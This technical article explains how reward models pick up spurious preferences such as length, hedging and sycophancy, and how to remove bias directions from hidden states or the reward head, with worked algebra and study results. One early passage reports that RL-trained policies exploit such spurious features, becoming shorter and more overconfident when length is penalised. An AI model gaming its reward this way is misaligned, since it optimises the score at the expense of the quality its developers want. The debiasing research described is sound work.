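# Removing a Bias Direction from a Model: When Linear Erasure Works and When the Bias Is Not Linear

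## Spurious preferences and the idea of a bias direction

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, meant to measure how good the response is. Developers train language models to earn high scores from it, or use it to pick the best of several candidate answers. The scores also vary with features other than quality, such as length, a confident tone, agreement with the user or a familiar style. A spurious preference, or bias, is a tendency to score responses by such a feature or to produce responses that have it. One remedy that takes little compute is to find the direction in the model's internal states along which the bias varies and subtract it, which works well for some biases and badly for others.

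Suppose the answer to a maths question is 102, and a model is given two responses to score: "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 102" and "The answer is 96". Anyone grading for correctness would pick the first. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on pairs worded this way, from datasets including a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard for reward models at the time, scored the hedged right answer above the plain wrong one in only 26.5% of pairs, where chance would give 50%.

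### How a feature gets into the score

Reward models learn from comparisons. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark one as chosen and the other as rejected. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual recipe: take a language model, add a small linear layer that outputs a single score $r$, and train on the assumption, due to Bradley and Terry, that

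$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A gap of 0 between the two responses' scores means even odds, a gap of 1 means the chosen response is preferred about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over the pairs. This loss depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it.

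This loss doesn't depend on why the chosen response won. If chosen responses contain more lists than rejected ones, a bonus for lists lowers the loss. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) counted such imbalances in 2,500 examples from the preference data behind several open reward models. When only one answer had list-style formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. A reward model whose only input was the formatting would fit those pairs best by scoring the formatted answer $\ln(0.655/0.345) \approx 0.64$ points higher.

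Some of that bonus may be deserved, because answers with lists can be better organised. Hedging also gives some evidence about correctness. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), language models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A penalty on hedging becomes a bias when it outweighs the correctness of the answer being judged, as it did with 102 and 96.

Annotators also have their own tastes. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where the public compares chatbots, warns that voters may favour longer, more confident or emoji-laden answers of similar quality, and that some may not read both answers carefully. This is a caution about the data rather than a measured effect. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured a penalty for hedging in an older reward model, which gave plain openings an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. It traced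 the penalty to annotators who had chosen hedged texts slightly less often.

Reward models can rely on a feature much more than people do. To isolate individual features from others that usually occur with them, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite responses to amplify one feature and leave the rest unchanged. They tested length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. Averaged over the five features, the presence of the feature in the rewritten pairs correlated at +0.36 with the reward model's choice and at −0.12 with the human majority's, so people mildly disliked what the model rewarded. The human data consist of 100 pairs per feature with three judgements each, which makes the averages more trustworthy than the figure for any single feature.

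The language model that developers train or filter with these scores is the policy. The simplest way to apply pressure to it is best-of-N: sample N responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. If several are about equally good, the bias decides. Reinforcement learning pushes harder. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the policy that does best under this arrangement has a known form, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use as their starting point:

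$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose two answers are equally good, but one earns a bonus $b$ for sounding sure. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the confident answer by $e^{b/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.02$, the value in one of their experiments, a bonus of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 148. Real training stops short of the optimum, but a small flaw in the score can still become a large one in the policy. Penalising one spurious feature does not remove the incentive to exploit others, because spurious features correlate with each other as well as with quality. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length, the policy's answers got shorter and more overconfident.

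### Hidden states, the reward head and directions

As a model processes a text, it computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token at every layer. In an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, the list has 4,096 entries, so one can picture each text as a point on a map with 4,096 axes instead of two.

The reward head is the last step, and it is very simple. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for looking inside reward models, writes it as

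$$r = w^\top h + b,$$

where $h$ is the final hidden state at the last token, $w$ is a fixed vector of weights and $b$ is a constant. Picture $w$ as a ruler lying across the map: the score is how far along the ruler the pin sits. All the complicated processing happens before this step. It follows that a bias can affect the score only by moving $h$ along $w$. A feature that shifts the hidden state at right angles to $w$ leaves the score where it was, however easy the feature is to detect.

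A direction is a vector of length one in this space, along which some feature is thought to vary. Researchers look for one by writing contrast pairs, two texts that ideally differ only in that feature, such as a hedged and a plain version of the same answer. If adding a hedge shifts a text's position in the space the same way whatever the question, that shared shift is a candidate direction for hedging.

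The projection of a hidden state $h$ onto a unit vector $p$ measures how much of that direction $h$ contains, and is given by the number $p^\top h$. To remove the direction, we subtract this component from the hidden state, which leaves $h - (p^\top h)\,p$. All the resulting hidden states lie in the hyperplane perpendicular to $p$, so two texts whose hidden states differed only along $p$ now have identical ones.

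A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that predicts from a model's hidden states whether a feature is present. A linear probe does this by finding a flat boundary that separates hidden states with the feature from those without it. Probes are usually scored by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random example with the feature above a random example without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. In *Wrong with Confidence*, sorting wrong answers from right ones by how sure they sound gives an AUC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell verbose answers from concise ones, and these reached 0.99 or more on four of their five reward models.

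Steering changes a language model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a multiple of a direction from its hidden states while it generates text. For example, adding an English-to-French direction should move the output towards French. A reward model doesn't generate text, so the equivalent is to add the direction and see how the score changes. Nadaf's library does this for directions such as confidence and verbosity.

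Finding a feature with a probe does not show that the model uses it, and Nadaf's results give a reason to take this seriously. For two reward models, he computed how much each internal component contributes to the score along $w$, then swapped the components' activations between preferred and rejected responses and measured how the score changed. The two rankings had an average correlation of −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other, so the computed contributions did not predict the effects of the swaps. They failed because of the nonlinear layers between a component and the head. Only the linear head comes after the final hidden state, so one can calculate the effect of an edit there exactly.

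### A hypothesis about concepts

Why expect a bias to have a direction at all? The usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that high-level concepts correspond to directions in a model's representation space. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, present it as something to be made precise and tested, and describe its appeal with the words "were it true". They point out that people mean at least three things by it:

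- The differences between paired words or texts all point the same way: "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man".
- A linear probe can measure the concept, for instance whether the next word will be French.
- Adding a vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

Park and colleagues proved that the three readings are compatible, given a suitable way of measuring angles in the space. They also found directions for a range of concepts in the language model LLaMA-2. Their theory covers only the last layer.

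The linear representation hypothesis is false if it is meant to cover all features. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects the counterexamples. Some language models place the days of the week on a circle, and others place numbers on a spiral. A single direction can't represent the weekly cycle because it would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends. A weaker version, that some features are linear, is almost impossible to refute because a defender can always reply that a failed case was not one of those features. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name the model, layer, feature and data, and to state whether it is about the model containing the feature or using it.

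Whether a model's encoding looks linear can depend on which feature is probed. One example is a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black" and "white" pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, which suggests a nonlinear encoding. Probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%, so the encoding was linear but based on whose piece it was rather than its color.

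Good probe accuracy can also mislead. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a linear classifier may separate two classes even when no consistent direction leads from one to the other, and an edit needs such a direction. A probe may also learn features that correlate with its target. In an example from Park and colleagues, French text is disproportionately about men, so a probe for French would partly learn "male", and removing the probe's direction would also remove some of the "male" feature.

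### Four structures a bias may have

For someone who wants to remove a bias, the question is how the hidden states carry it. There are four possibilities worth keeping apart (the examples are illustrations, not findings):

- A one-direction bias lies along a single line, so subtracting that line takes it out. An example would be a score that drops by the same amount whenever an answer opens with "I'm not sure, but", whatever the question.
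- A multi-directional bias runs along several directions, so that removing one leaves part of it. Imagine a teacher who overrates long essays partly for their page count and partly for their many examples: hide the page count and the examples still impress.
- An entangled bias shares its direction with a useful signal, so that removing one removes the other. Agreeing with a user who thinks Paris is the capital of France is correct, agreeing with one who thinks it is Lyon is not, and a direction for "agrees with the user" serves both cases.
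- A nonlinear bias has an encoding that is curved or depends on context, so that no fixed direction captures it. Bullet points might shift the hidden state one way in a recipe and quite another way in a letter of condolence.

A real bias can combine these. A bias can also resist a linear fix without being nonlinear. An entangled bias may be perfectly linear and removable with a single subtraction, but the fix fails because the subtraction also removes other information. A multi-directional bias may need only a few more subtractions. Sometimes the bias has one clean direction, but the contrast pairs gave a different one. Conversely, a mildly curved bias may shrink so much once its main direction is removed that the linear fix works for practical purposes.

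Fein and colleagues classified biases related to length, expressed uncertainty and answer position (a preference for an option because of its place in the list) as correctable by removing directions. They found sycophancy and model style (the tendency to reward text that resembles the output of particular language models) resistant to this method.

They state explicitly that the sorting describes which biases a linear fix can correct, not whether the underlying geometry is linear. They explain sycophancy by saying that agreement is "co-linear with useful signals", which describes a bias entangled with those signals rather than a nonlinear one. The correctable biases also aren't uniform. In the smallest Skywork model they tested, a classifier could still detect length with an AUC of 0.77 after they had removed one direction, which suggests that length is multi-directional in that model. The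 sorting is best read as a prediction about each bias in each reward model. It would be wrong for any model where a length bias survived the subtraction, or where the subtraction removed sycophancy and left the useful agreement intact.

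## Building contrast pairs and estimating the direction

A bias direction is an average over example texts, so the first step is to decide what those texts should share and where they should differ. It helps to state the bias as a rule that the reward model breaks. Fein and colleagues' rule for length was that, at equal correctness, extra words alone should not make a wrong answer win. They did not require reward models to ignore length altogether. For hedging, they ranked plain right answers first, then hedged right ones, then hedged wrong ones, and plain wrong ones last. Such a rule determines what a pair has to vary (the wording) and what it has to keep the same (the question and the answer). A vaguer rule, such as that length should never affect the score, would treat a reward model's preference for a worked solution over a bare number as a bias.

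The steps after setting the rule are building the contrast pairs, choosing the layer and token, estimating the direction, and testing it on texts not used in the estimate.

### Writing the pairs

The safest way to build a contrast pair is to delete the feature from a text and leave the rest unchanged. To study Markdown formatting, *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write 500 formatted answers and then remove the markup without changing the words. A script checked that no markup remained, and the researchers read 50 of the pairs themselves.

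Rewriting is harder to control. To vary length, Fein and colleagues asked a language model to make correct maths solutions two to three times longer, and the average rose from 171 words to 477. The instruction also asked for more explanation and context, so the long versions differ in more than word count. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used tighter rewrites, in which a language model inserted one flaw into each of 784 answers on law, policy and compliance while keeping the length and structure. Law students reviewed the pairs, and the flawed versions were only about 1% longer.

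The usual estimator, difference of means, subtracts the average hidden state without the feature from the average with it. With $n$ matched pairs, this equals the average of the differences within pairs:

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i^+ - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i^- = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (h_i^+ - h_i^-), \qquad p = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}.$$

Suppose each difference is the sum of a shift $a$ from the hedging, a shift $c$ from whatever else changes every time, and a remainder $e_i$ that varies randomly from pair to pair. Then the average difference is $d = a + c + \bar{e}$, where $\bar{e}$ is the average remainder. Adding pairs shrinks $\bar{e}$ towards zero but doesn't change $c$.

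"I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 102" has seven more words than "The answer is 102", so $c$ includes the effect of the added length on the hidden state, and the uncertainty direction may partly encode length. A control pair can measure this effect by comparing the plain answer with "As you asked me in your question, the answer is 102", which adds seven words without expressing doubt. Suppose the hedge moves the hidden state by 2.0 along $p$ and the neutral opening moves it by 0.5. About a quarter of the shift then comes from having an opening, and it would be better to rebuild the direction using the neutral opening in place of the plain answer.

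Pairs that contrast all agreement with all disagreement do not separate sycophancy from agreement with true claims, however closely their wording is matched. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, computed a direction from such pairs in a Llama model, and steering with it also made the model less willing to agree that the Earth is round. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, instead varied separately whether the model agrees with the user and whether the user is right. They kept only questions that the model answers correctly when the user offers no opinion, so that they would not mistake ignorance for sycophancy.

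The table lists common confounds with a control pair for each. If a direction is good, the hidden states of a control pair should differ little along it.

| Direction wanted | What may come with it | Control pair |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Extra words | A neutral opening of the same length, against none |
| Length | Extra facts or steps | An answer padded with repetition, against the original |
| Servile agreement | All agreement | Agreeing with a true claim, against disagreeing with it |
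| Praise of the user | Phrases that only look like praise | A lukewarm "perfectly adequate", against no comment |
| Formatting | Rewording | A reworded plain answer, against the original plain answer |
| Answer position | The option's letter | The same option in the same place under another letter |
| Any style | Correctness | A right answer, against a wrong one in the same style |

Liu and colleagues keep only "fooled" pairs, where the reward model scores the flawed answer higher. The cosine between the resulting direction and the reward head $w$ (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) rose from −0.05 with all pairs to +0.24 with fooled ones. The filter guarantees a positive cosine, because each difference $h^+ - h^-$ in a fooled pair has a positive product with $w$, so their average must too. Liu and colleagues nevertheless take the rise as a sign that fooled pairs better isolate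 what the model rewards. The filter focuses the estimate on errors that affect the score, but it also favours pairs where some unrelated difference happened to raise the score, so the control pairs are still necessary.

### Layer and token

Fein and colleagues use the final-layer hidden state at the last token, which is the input to the reward head. In a model that processes text from left to right, only the last token's hidden state can depend on the whole response. It helps if both texts in a pair end in the same word, as the hedging pairs do. If they end in different answers, each answer should appear equally often on both sides of the contrast, or the direction will partly encode which answer came last.

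A correction at an earlier layer needs a direction estimated at that layer, where the same pairs can give a direction with a different meaning. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, Vennemeyer and colleagues compared the direction for agreeing with a user who is wrong with the direction for agreeing with a user who is right. The cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10 and about 0.07 by layer 25. In the early layers, even well-designed pairs therefore give a direction for agreement in general, whether the user is right or wrong.

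This makes it risky to choose a layer only by how well it predicts the behaviour. Buchan chose layer 8 because agreement was easiest to predict from it, with an AUC of 0.81 against 0.72 at layer 24. That criterion favours a layer that encodes agreement of any kind. A better criterion is how well the layer separates the target pairs from the control pairs, provided that editing the layer still changes the model's behaviour. In Buchan's model, steering at layer 24 had almost no effect.

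### Four estimators

Difference of means has no settings to tune and gives the average shift. Logistic regression fits weights $v$ so that $\sigma(v^\top h + b)$ predicts whether the feature is present, and takes $v$ as the direction. This direction best separates the two classes, but it may not be the one along which the feature moves the hidden state most. Suppose hedging shifts hidden states by 1 on one axis and by 0.1 on another, while unrelated differences between texts scatter them independently, with a standard deviation of 1 on the first axis and 0.1 on the second. If the scatter is bell-shaped, the best weight on each axis is the shift divided by the variance, which gives $1/1 = 1$ on the first and $0.1/0.01 = 10$ on the second. The classifier's direction therefore lies almost entirely along the second axis, although hedging shifts hidden states ten times as far along the first.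 Subtracting that direction would leave about 98% of the shift in place.

Principal component analysis of the pair differences finds the unit vector $u$ that maximises the average of $(u^\top(h_i^+ - h_i^-))^2$. If the pairs share one strong shift, the result is close to the difference of means. If they vary more in something else, such as how many words the rewriting added, the top component can capture that instead. Standard software subtracts the mean difference first, which would remove the shared shift. The method also returns further components, which are useful when a bias runs along several directions.

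A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. It learns these features without labels, so researchers then have to identify which ones correspond to the bias. Sun and colleagues scored each feature by how much more active it was on formatted text than on plain text, divided by how much that difference varied, and kept the top ten. They reused public autoencoders trained on the base language model. These autoencoders rebuilt the hidden states of Llama-based reward models well only in layers 0 to 9, so they are of little use at the final layer.

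*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of all four methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma language models, with 144 training examples per concept. The detection test measured how well each method ranked texts with the concept above texts without it, including decoys that used a related word in another sense. In the steering test, a language model gave the output separate ratings from 0 to 2 for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating reduces it sharply.

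| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Principal component of differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Principal component of texts with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |
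| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Difference of means and the linear probe tie on detection, but difference of means steers more than twice as well, as one would expect if probes often behave like the classifier in the two-axis example. Principal components scored low, but neither version used matched pairs, so the scores aren't evidence against using principal components on such pairs. Detection was fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. Steering here means putting a concept into generated text, so the steering results are indirect evidence about removing a bias from a score.

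Autoencoders did better in a later study, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), which matched their features to the tags that users give posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, and kept the 50 best matches. For several forums, steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that had scored 0.615 in the original benchmark, though prompting still worked better. Much of the earlier weakness therefore lay in choosing and labelling features. But Jørgensen and Hansen could use any features that matched a tag well, while someone removing a bias needs a feature for that particular bias, and the autoencoder's dictionary may not contain one.

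Sun and colleagues call sparse decomposition a prerequisite for effective debiasing. When they subtracted the difference of means, the average accuracies of six reward models fell from a range of 66.5–70.5% to 47.6–59.5%. But they subtracted the whole average difference from every text instead of projecting it out, so the edit also shifted texts that had no formatting. The result is a good argument against a constant shift in the middle of a network, but it doesn't show that difference of means finds the wrong direction, so difference of means is still the sensible default.

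### How many pairs, and from which texts

Fein and colleagues mostly used 500 examples per dataset to build a direction, and 1,172 for BigBench, a collection of varied tasks. Liu and colleagues had only about 20 training pairs for each kind of flaw, and fewer after filtering. The number of pairs needed depends on how much they vary. If the remainders $e_i$ are typically five times as long as the shared shift, the cosine between the estimated direction and the one that unlimited pairs would give is roughly $1/\sqrt{1 + 25/n}$, which is 0.67 with 20 pairs, 0.92 with 144 and 0.98 with 500. To check whether there are enough pairs, one can split them in half, estimate a direction from each half and compute the cosine between the two. A low cosine means there are too few pairs. This check can't rule out a confound, because both halves would share it.

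Open-ended prompts have no single correct answer to lengthen, so Fein and colleagues sampled responses instead. A small Llama model wrote 64 responses to each of 293 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions for testing chat models. The two longest responses to each prompt served as positives and the two shortest as negatives, giving 586 of each. Each prompt counts equally on both sides, so the topic cancels. Other properties that come with length do not cancel, since the longest responses may also be the most detailed or the most rambling. Liu and colleagues built a similar direction from the longest and shortest quarters of a set of answers, and found that positions along it correlated at only 0.20 with differences in token count. However, they measured this on pairs matched for length, which would keep the correlation low in any case.

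Fein and colleagues built a new length direction instead of reusing their earlier one from mathematics, arguing that the dataset behind a probe matters in open-ended settings. The mathematics direction had transferred unevenly to RewardBench 2, whose prompts are more varied. Removing it cut the correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07 in an older reward model based on DeBERTa, but raised it from 0.37 to 0.44 in one from AllenAI. They read the rise as a repair because the AllenAI model had penalised verbose solutions in mathematics, but on RewardBench 2 its scores already rose with length before the removal. The transfer was probably uneven because the direction encodes something like "a more fully spelled-out solution". A long maths solution spells out its steps, while a long answer to an open question adds examples, caveats and new points, which may not change the hidden state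 in the same way.

Directions may not carry over between reward models either. When Sun and colleagues chose formatting features on a Skywork model and suppressed them in a Tulu model with the same base architecture, the Tulu model's average accuracy fell from 66.5% to 60.0%. Suppressing features chosen on the Tulu model itself instead raised its accuracy to 68.1%.

For the same reason, held-out data should differ from the training pairs in more than wording. Buchan split his items by topic, so that no topic appeared on both sides of the split. Liu and colleagues used 20% of their professional pairs to estimate directions, 10% to set the strength of the edit and 70% for testing. They used another 419 general-purpose pairs only for testing.

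## What removing a direction does to a reward score

If the reward head is linear, so that $r = w^\top h + b$, a few lines of algebra give the effect on every score of removing an estimated bias direction $p$. The constant $b$ cancels in any comparison of two scores, so it can be ignored here.

### Editing the hidden states or editing the head

Removing $p$ changes a hidden state $h$ into $h - (p^\top h)\,p$. The new score is

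$$w^\top\big(h - (p^\top h)\,p\big) = w^\top h - (w^\top p)(p^\top h) = \big(w - (w^\top p)\,p\big)^\top h.$$

The last expression is the original hidden state scored by a different head, $w' = w - (w^\top p)\,p$, so removing the direction from every hidden state gives exactly the same scores as removing it once from $w$. Fein and colleagues edit the hidden states, while Liu and colleagues edit the head, in a method they call HARVE. Editing the head is more convenient because you can save the new weights and run the model as usual. It leaves the hidden states unchanged, so a probe can still find the feature in them. This matters for linear guardedness (the condition in which no linear predictor of the feature beats a constant guess), but it doesn't affect the score.

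The size of the edit depends on $w^\top p$, which is the length of $w$ times the cosine between $w$ and $p$. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016, so removing a random direction hardly changes the head. Directions for real features overlap with the head far more. In an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, Nadaf measured cosines of 0.340 for agreement, 0.323 for verbosity and 0.245 for hedging. Even so, removing the agreement direction would shorten the head by only about 6%.

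Nadaf also added multiples of each direction to the model's internal state and found that the score rose in a straight line. This is probably a property of the linear head, which gives a straight line for any vector added to its input, including a random one. For all six concepts he tested, the slope was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine, as the formula predicts for additions at or near the head if $w$ has a length of about 2.9. The straight lines are therefore probably weak evidence that the model represents the concepts linearly, although Nadaf takes them as a strong sign that it does.

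### Bias removed and quality lost

Suppose the hidden states of two responses differ by $d$. The reward model's score gap between them is $w^\top d$, and after the removal it is

$$w'^\top d = w^\top d - (w^\top p)(p^\top d).$$

So the pair loses $(w^\top p)(p^\top d)$ of its gap.

Now let $p$ be the normalized difference of means from a set of contrast pairs. The average difference in those pairs is $\bar d = \lVert \bar d \rVert\, p$, so their average gap after the removal is $\lVert \bar d \rVert (w^\top p) - (w^\top p)\lVert \bar d \rVert = 0$. This holds however the model encodes the bias, so the average gap would be zero even if the bias were entangled or multi-directional, or if the pairs were matched at random. A zero average gap on the pairs used to compute $p$ therefore confirms little more than that the code works.

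An average gap of zero can also hide a strong preference. If the gap is −1 in nine pairs out of ten and +9 in the tenth, the average is zero, but one side still scores higher in 90% of pairs. Counting how often each side scores higher, on pairs that were not used to build the direction, is a better measure. Any average gap that remains on these new pairs comes entirely from the difference between their average shift and that of the original pairs. New questions with the same hedging sentence are therefore an easier test than new ways of hedging.

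The same reasoning applies to features that vary by degree, such as length. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits the head along the direction that co-varies with an attribute across ordinary responses. At full strength, the edit removes all linear correlation between the score and the attribute, but on the data used to compute the direction, this is again true by construction. For a feature that is either present or absent, the covariance direction is the difference of means, so zero correlation and a zero average gap are the same result.

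The formula is more informative about side effects. Let $q$ be the difference between a better and a worse answer written in the same style, so that $w^\top q$ is the reward model's quality margin. Removing $p$ costs

$$(w^\top p)(p^\top q)$$

of that margin. One can compute this before erasing anything, by running a set of quality pairs through the model once and storing their hidden states. The cost is zero if the head ignores $p$ or if quality doesn't vary along $p$. If the two factors have opposite signs, the margin grows.

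Removal reduces the original margin by the fraction $\cos(w,p)\cos(p,q)/\cos(w,q)$, which is 15% when the cosines are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 respectively. Computing the loss for each pair as well as on average shows which pairs change order, because a pair does so whenever its loss exceeds its margin. Overlap between bias and quality may be common. In the same Skywork model, Nadaf found cosines of 0.534 to 0.917 between directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity.

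Removing a direction can narrow the gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses while barely changing accuracy. When Fein and colleagues removed answer-position directions from Skywork-Qwen-8B, its accuracy on RewardBench 2 went from 85.4% to 85.3%, but the average gap fell from 10.68 to 6.94. They regard narrower gaps as consistent with removing surface features that had inflated or deflated the scores. But the gap would also narrow if the removal had erased some of the score difference due to quality without reversing the order of many pairs. Measuring the gap on pairs that differ in quality but match in style could distinguish the two explanations.

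In either case, shrinking all score gaps by this much has the same effect on reinforcement learning with a drift penalty $\beta$ as raising $\beta$ by a factor of about 1.5, so the scores must be rescaled to compare policies fairly. The average score of chosen responses also fell from 8.99 to 6.38, so anyone who keeps only responses above a fixed score would have to reset the threshold.

### An example in two dimensions

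In this example, the head is $w = (2, 1)$ and the quality shift is $q = (1, 0)$, so the quality margin is 2. The table shows what removing the difference of means does for four biases. In the last two rows, each shift occurs in half the contexts.

| Bias shift | Direction $p$ | New head | Bias gap before | Bias gap after | Quality margin after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | 3 | 0 | 2 |
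| (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) | 10 | 0 | 0.8 |
| (0, 3) or (0, −3) | none | (2, 1) | 3 or −3 | 3 or −3 | 2 |
| (0, 3) or (3, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.5, −0.5) | 3 or 6 | −1.5 or 1.5 | 0.5 |

With a shift of (0, 3), the bias is at right angles to quality, and removing it costs nothing.

The shift (3, 4) is an entangled bias. Here $w^\top p = 2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$ and $p^\top q = 0.6$, so the removal reduces the margin by $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$, leaving 0.8. It also changes the head's weight on the second axis from +1 to −0.6, so any other feature along that axis that used to raise the score now lowers it.

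When the shift is (0, 3) in half of the contexts and (0, −3) in the rest, the mean shift is zero, so it gives no direction to remove. In real data the mean would not be exactly zero, and scaling the small remainder up to length one would produce an arbitrary direction. The average bias gap is also zero before any edit, so checking only the average would suggest that the model has no bias. Removing (0, 1) would still eliminate this bias, because both shifts lie on the second axis and both gaps would become zero. Averaging over all contexts misses this direction, but a separate average for each context would find it, as would principal component analysis of the pair differences.

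In the last row, the bias runs along two directions. Removing their average leaves a penalty of 1.5 in one kind of context and a bonus of 1.5 in the other. The average gap is necessarily zero, but both contexts are still biased. Removing the average also removes most of the quality margin.

### Removing part of a direction, or more than all of it

A strength $\alpha$ controls how much of the direction to subtract:

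$$w_\alpha = w - \alpha\,(w^\top p)\,p.$$

If $p$ is the difference of means, the average bias gap on the construction pairs becomes $(1-\alpha)$ times its original size, and the quality margin falls by $\alpha\,(w^\top p)(p^\top q)$. Half of the gap remains at $\alpha = 0.5$, and none remains at $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 1.5$ the gap is again half its original size but with the opposite sign, and the quality margin falls three times as much as at $\alpha = 0.5$.

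In the example with the shift (3, 4), the bias gap is $10(1-\alpha)$ and the quality margin is $2 - 1.2\alpha$. A better answer without the biased feature outscores a worse answer with it only if the strength $\alpha$ is above about 0.91. If the better answer is the one with the feature, it scores higher only if $\alpha$ is below about 1.07. Both comparisons therefore come out right only when $\alpha$ is between these values. For the shift (0, 3), which doesn't overlap with quality, the range is much wider, from 0.33 to 1.67.

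Reward models differ in how much removal they tolerate. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and checked whether each reward model gave higher scores to higher confidence on the questions it got right. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation between the highest-scoring confidence level and correctness rose from 0.18 with no removal to 0.39 at $\alpha = 1$, then dropped to 0.01 at $\alpha = 1.5$. In Skywork-Llama-8B, it was 0.35 both with no removal and at $\alpha = 0.5$, then fell to 0.13 at $\alpha = 1$. Full removal probably destroyed useful information in the Llama model's confidence directions.

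Choosing $\alpha$ for each model on held-out data therefore makes sense. *BiasReducer*'s rule favours larger score changes while limiting the loss of accuracy on held-out pairs. For a neutral feature such as length, an $\alpha$ above 1 turns a bonus into a penalty and is usually a mistake. Liu and colleagues chose values between 1.10 and 2.50, but their directions represent flaws such as made-up citations, which should lower the score.

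### Removing several directions

If two directions overlap, subtracting each one separately removes the shared part twice. Suppose a model with head (2, 1) has both the bias along (0, 1) and the bias along (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting both components from the original head gives

$$(2,1) - 1\,(0,1) - 2\,(0.6,0.8) = (0.8,\,-1.6).$$

With this head, the bias gaps are −4.8 for the shift (0, 3) and −4 for the shift (3, 4), so both biases have changed sign instead of disappearing.

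The remedy is to make the directions orthogonal first. The Gram–Schmidt procedure, which Fein and colleagues use, keeps one direction as it is, subtracts from the next whatever it shares with those already processed, and scales the remainder to length one. Here it keeps (0, 1) and turns (0.6, 0.8) into (1, 0). With orthogonal unit directions $u_1, \dots, u_K$, the new head and the quality lost are simple sums:

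$$w' = w - \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{K} (w^\top u_k)\,u_k, \qquad \text{quality lost} = \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{K} (w^\top u_k)(u_k^\top q).$$

If all the directions are removed at the same strength, their order doesn't affect the result, because the sum depends only on the space they span. In the two-dimensional example, the two directions span the whole plane, so removing both at full strength leaves the head at (0, 0) and every response gets the same score. With 4,096 dimensions, many more remain after each removal, but removing each further direction can still remove some of the quality signal.

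Nearly redundant directions can cause a numerical problem. Suppose we build four directions for answer position, each contrasting one option with the other three on equally many texts. The four average differences add up to zero, so almost nothing of the last one remains after the procedure has processed the other three. Scaling that remainder to length one would turn rounding errors into a direction, which the procedure would then remove from the model. Setting a minimum length for the remainder prevents this. Liu and colleagues set a similar threshold, though they use singular value decomposition instead.

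### Where the algebra stops

The formulas hold only if $h$ is the vector the head multiplies. Llama-style models rescale the hidden state to a standard length just before the head, so removing a direction before this step changes the scale of everything else. For example, scaling the hidden state (3, 4) to length one gives (0.6, 0.8). Removing the first axis beforehand gives (0, 4), which scales to (0, 1). The second coordinate rises from 0.8 to 1, although the edit changed only the first.

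Some heads aren't linear. OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model, one of the five that Fein and colleagues tested, is an example. OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2*, the model's information page, has users load it as a standard classification model. Microsoft's *Source code for DeBERTa.deberta.pooling* (2019) shows what such a model does before the final weights: it takes the hidden state of the first token, multiplies it by a matrix and applies a curved function. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists the default function as GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero. The score then has the form

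$$r = v^\top\, \mathrm{GELU}(Ah + c) + b.$$

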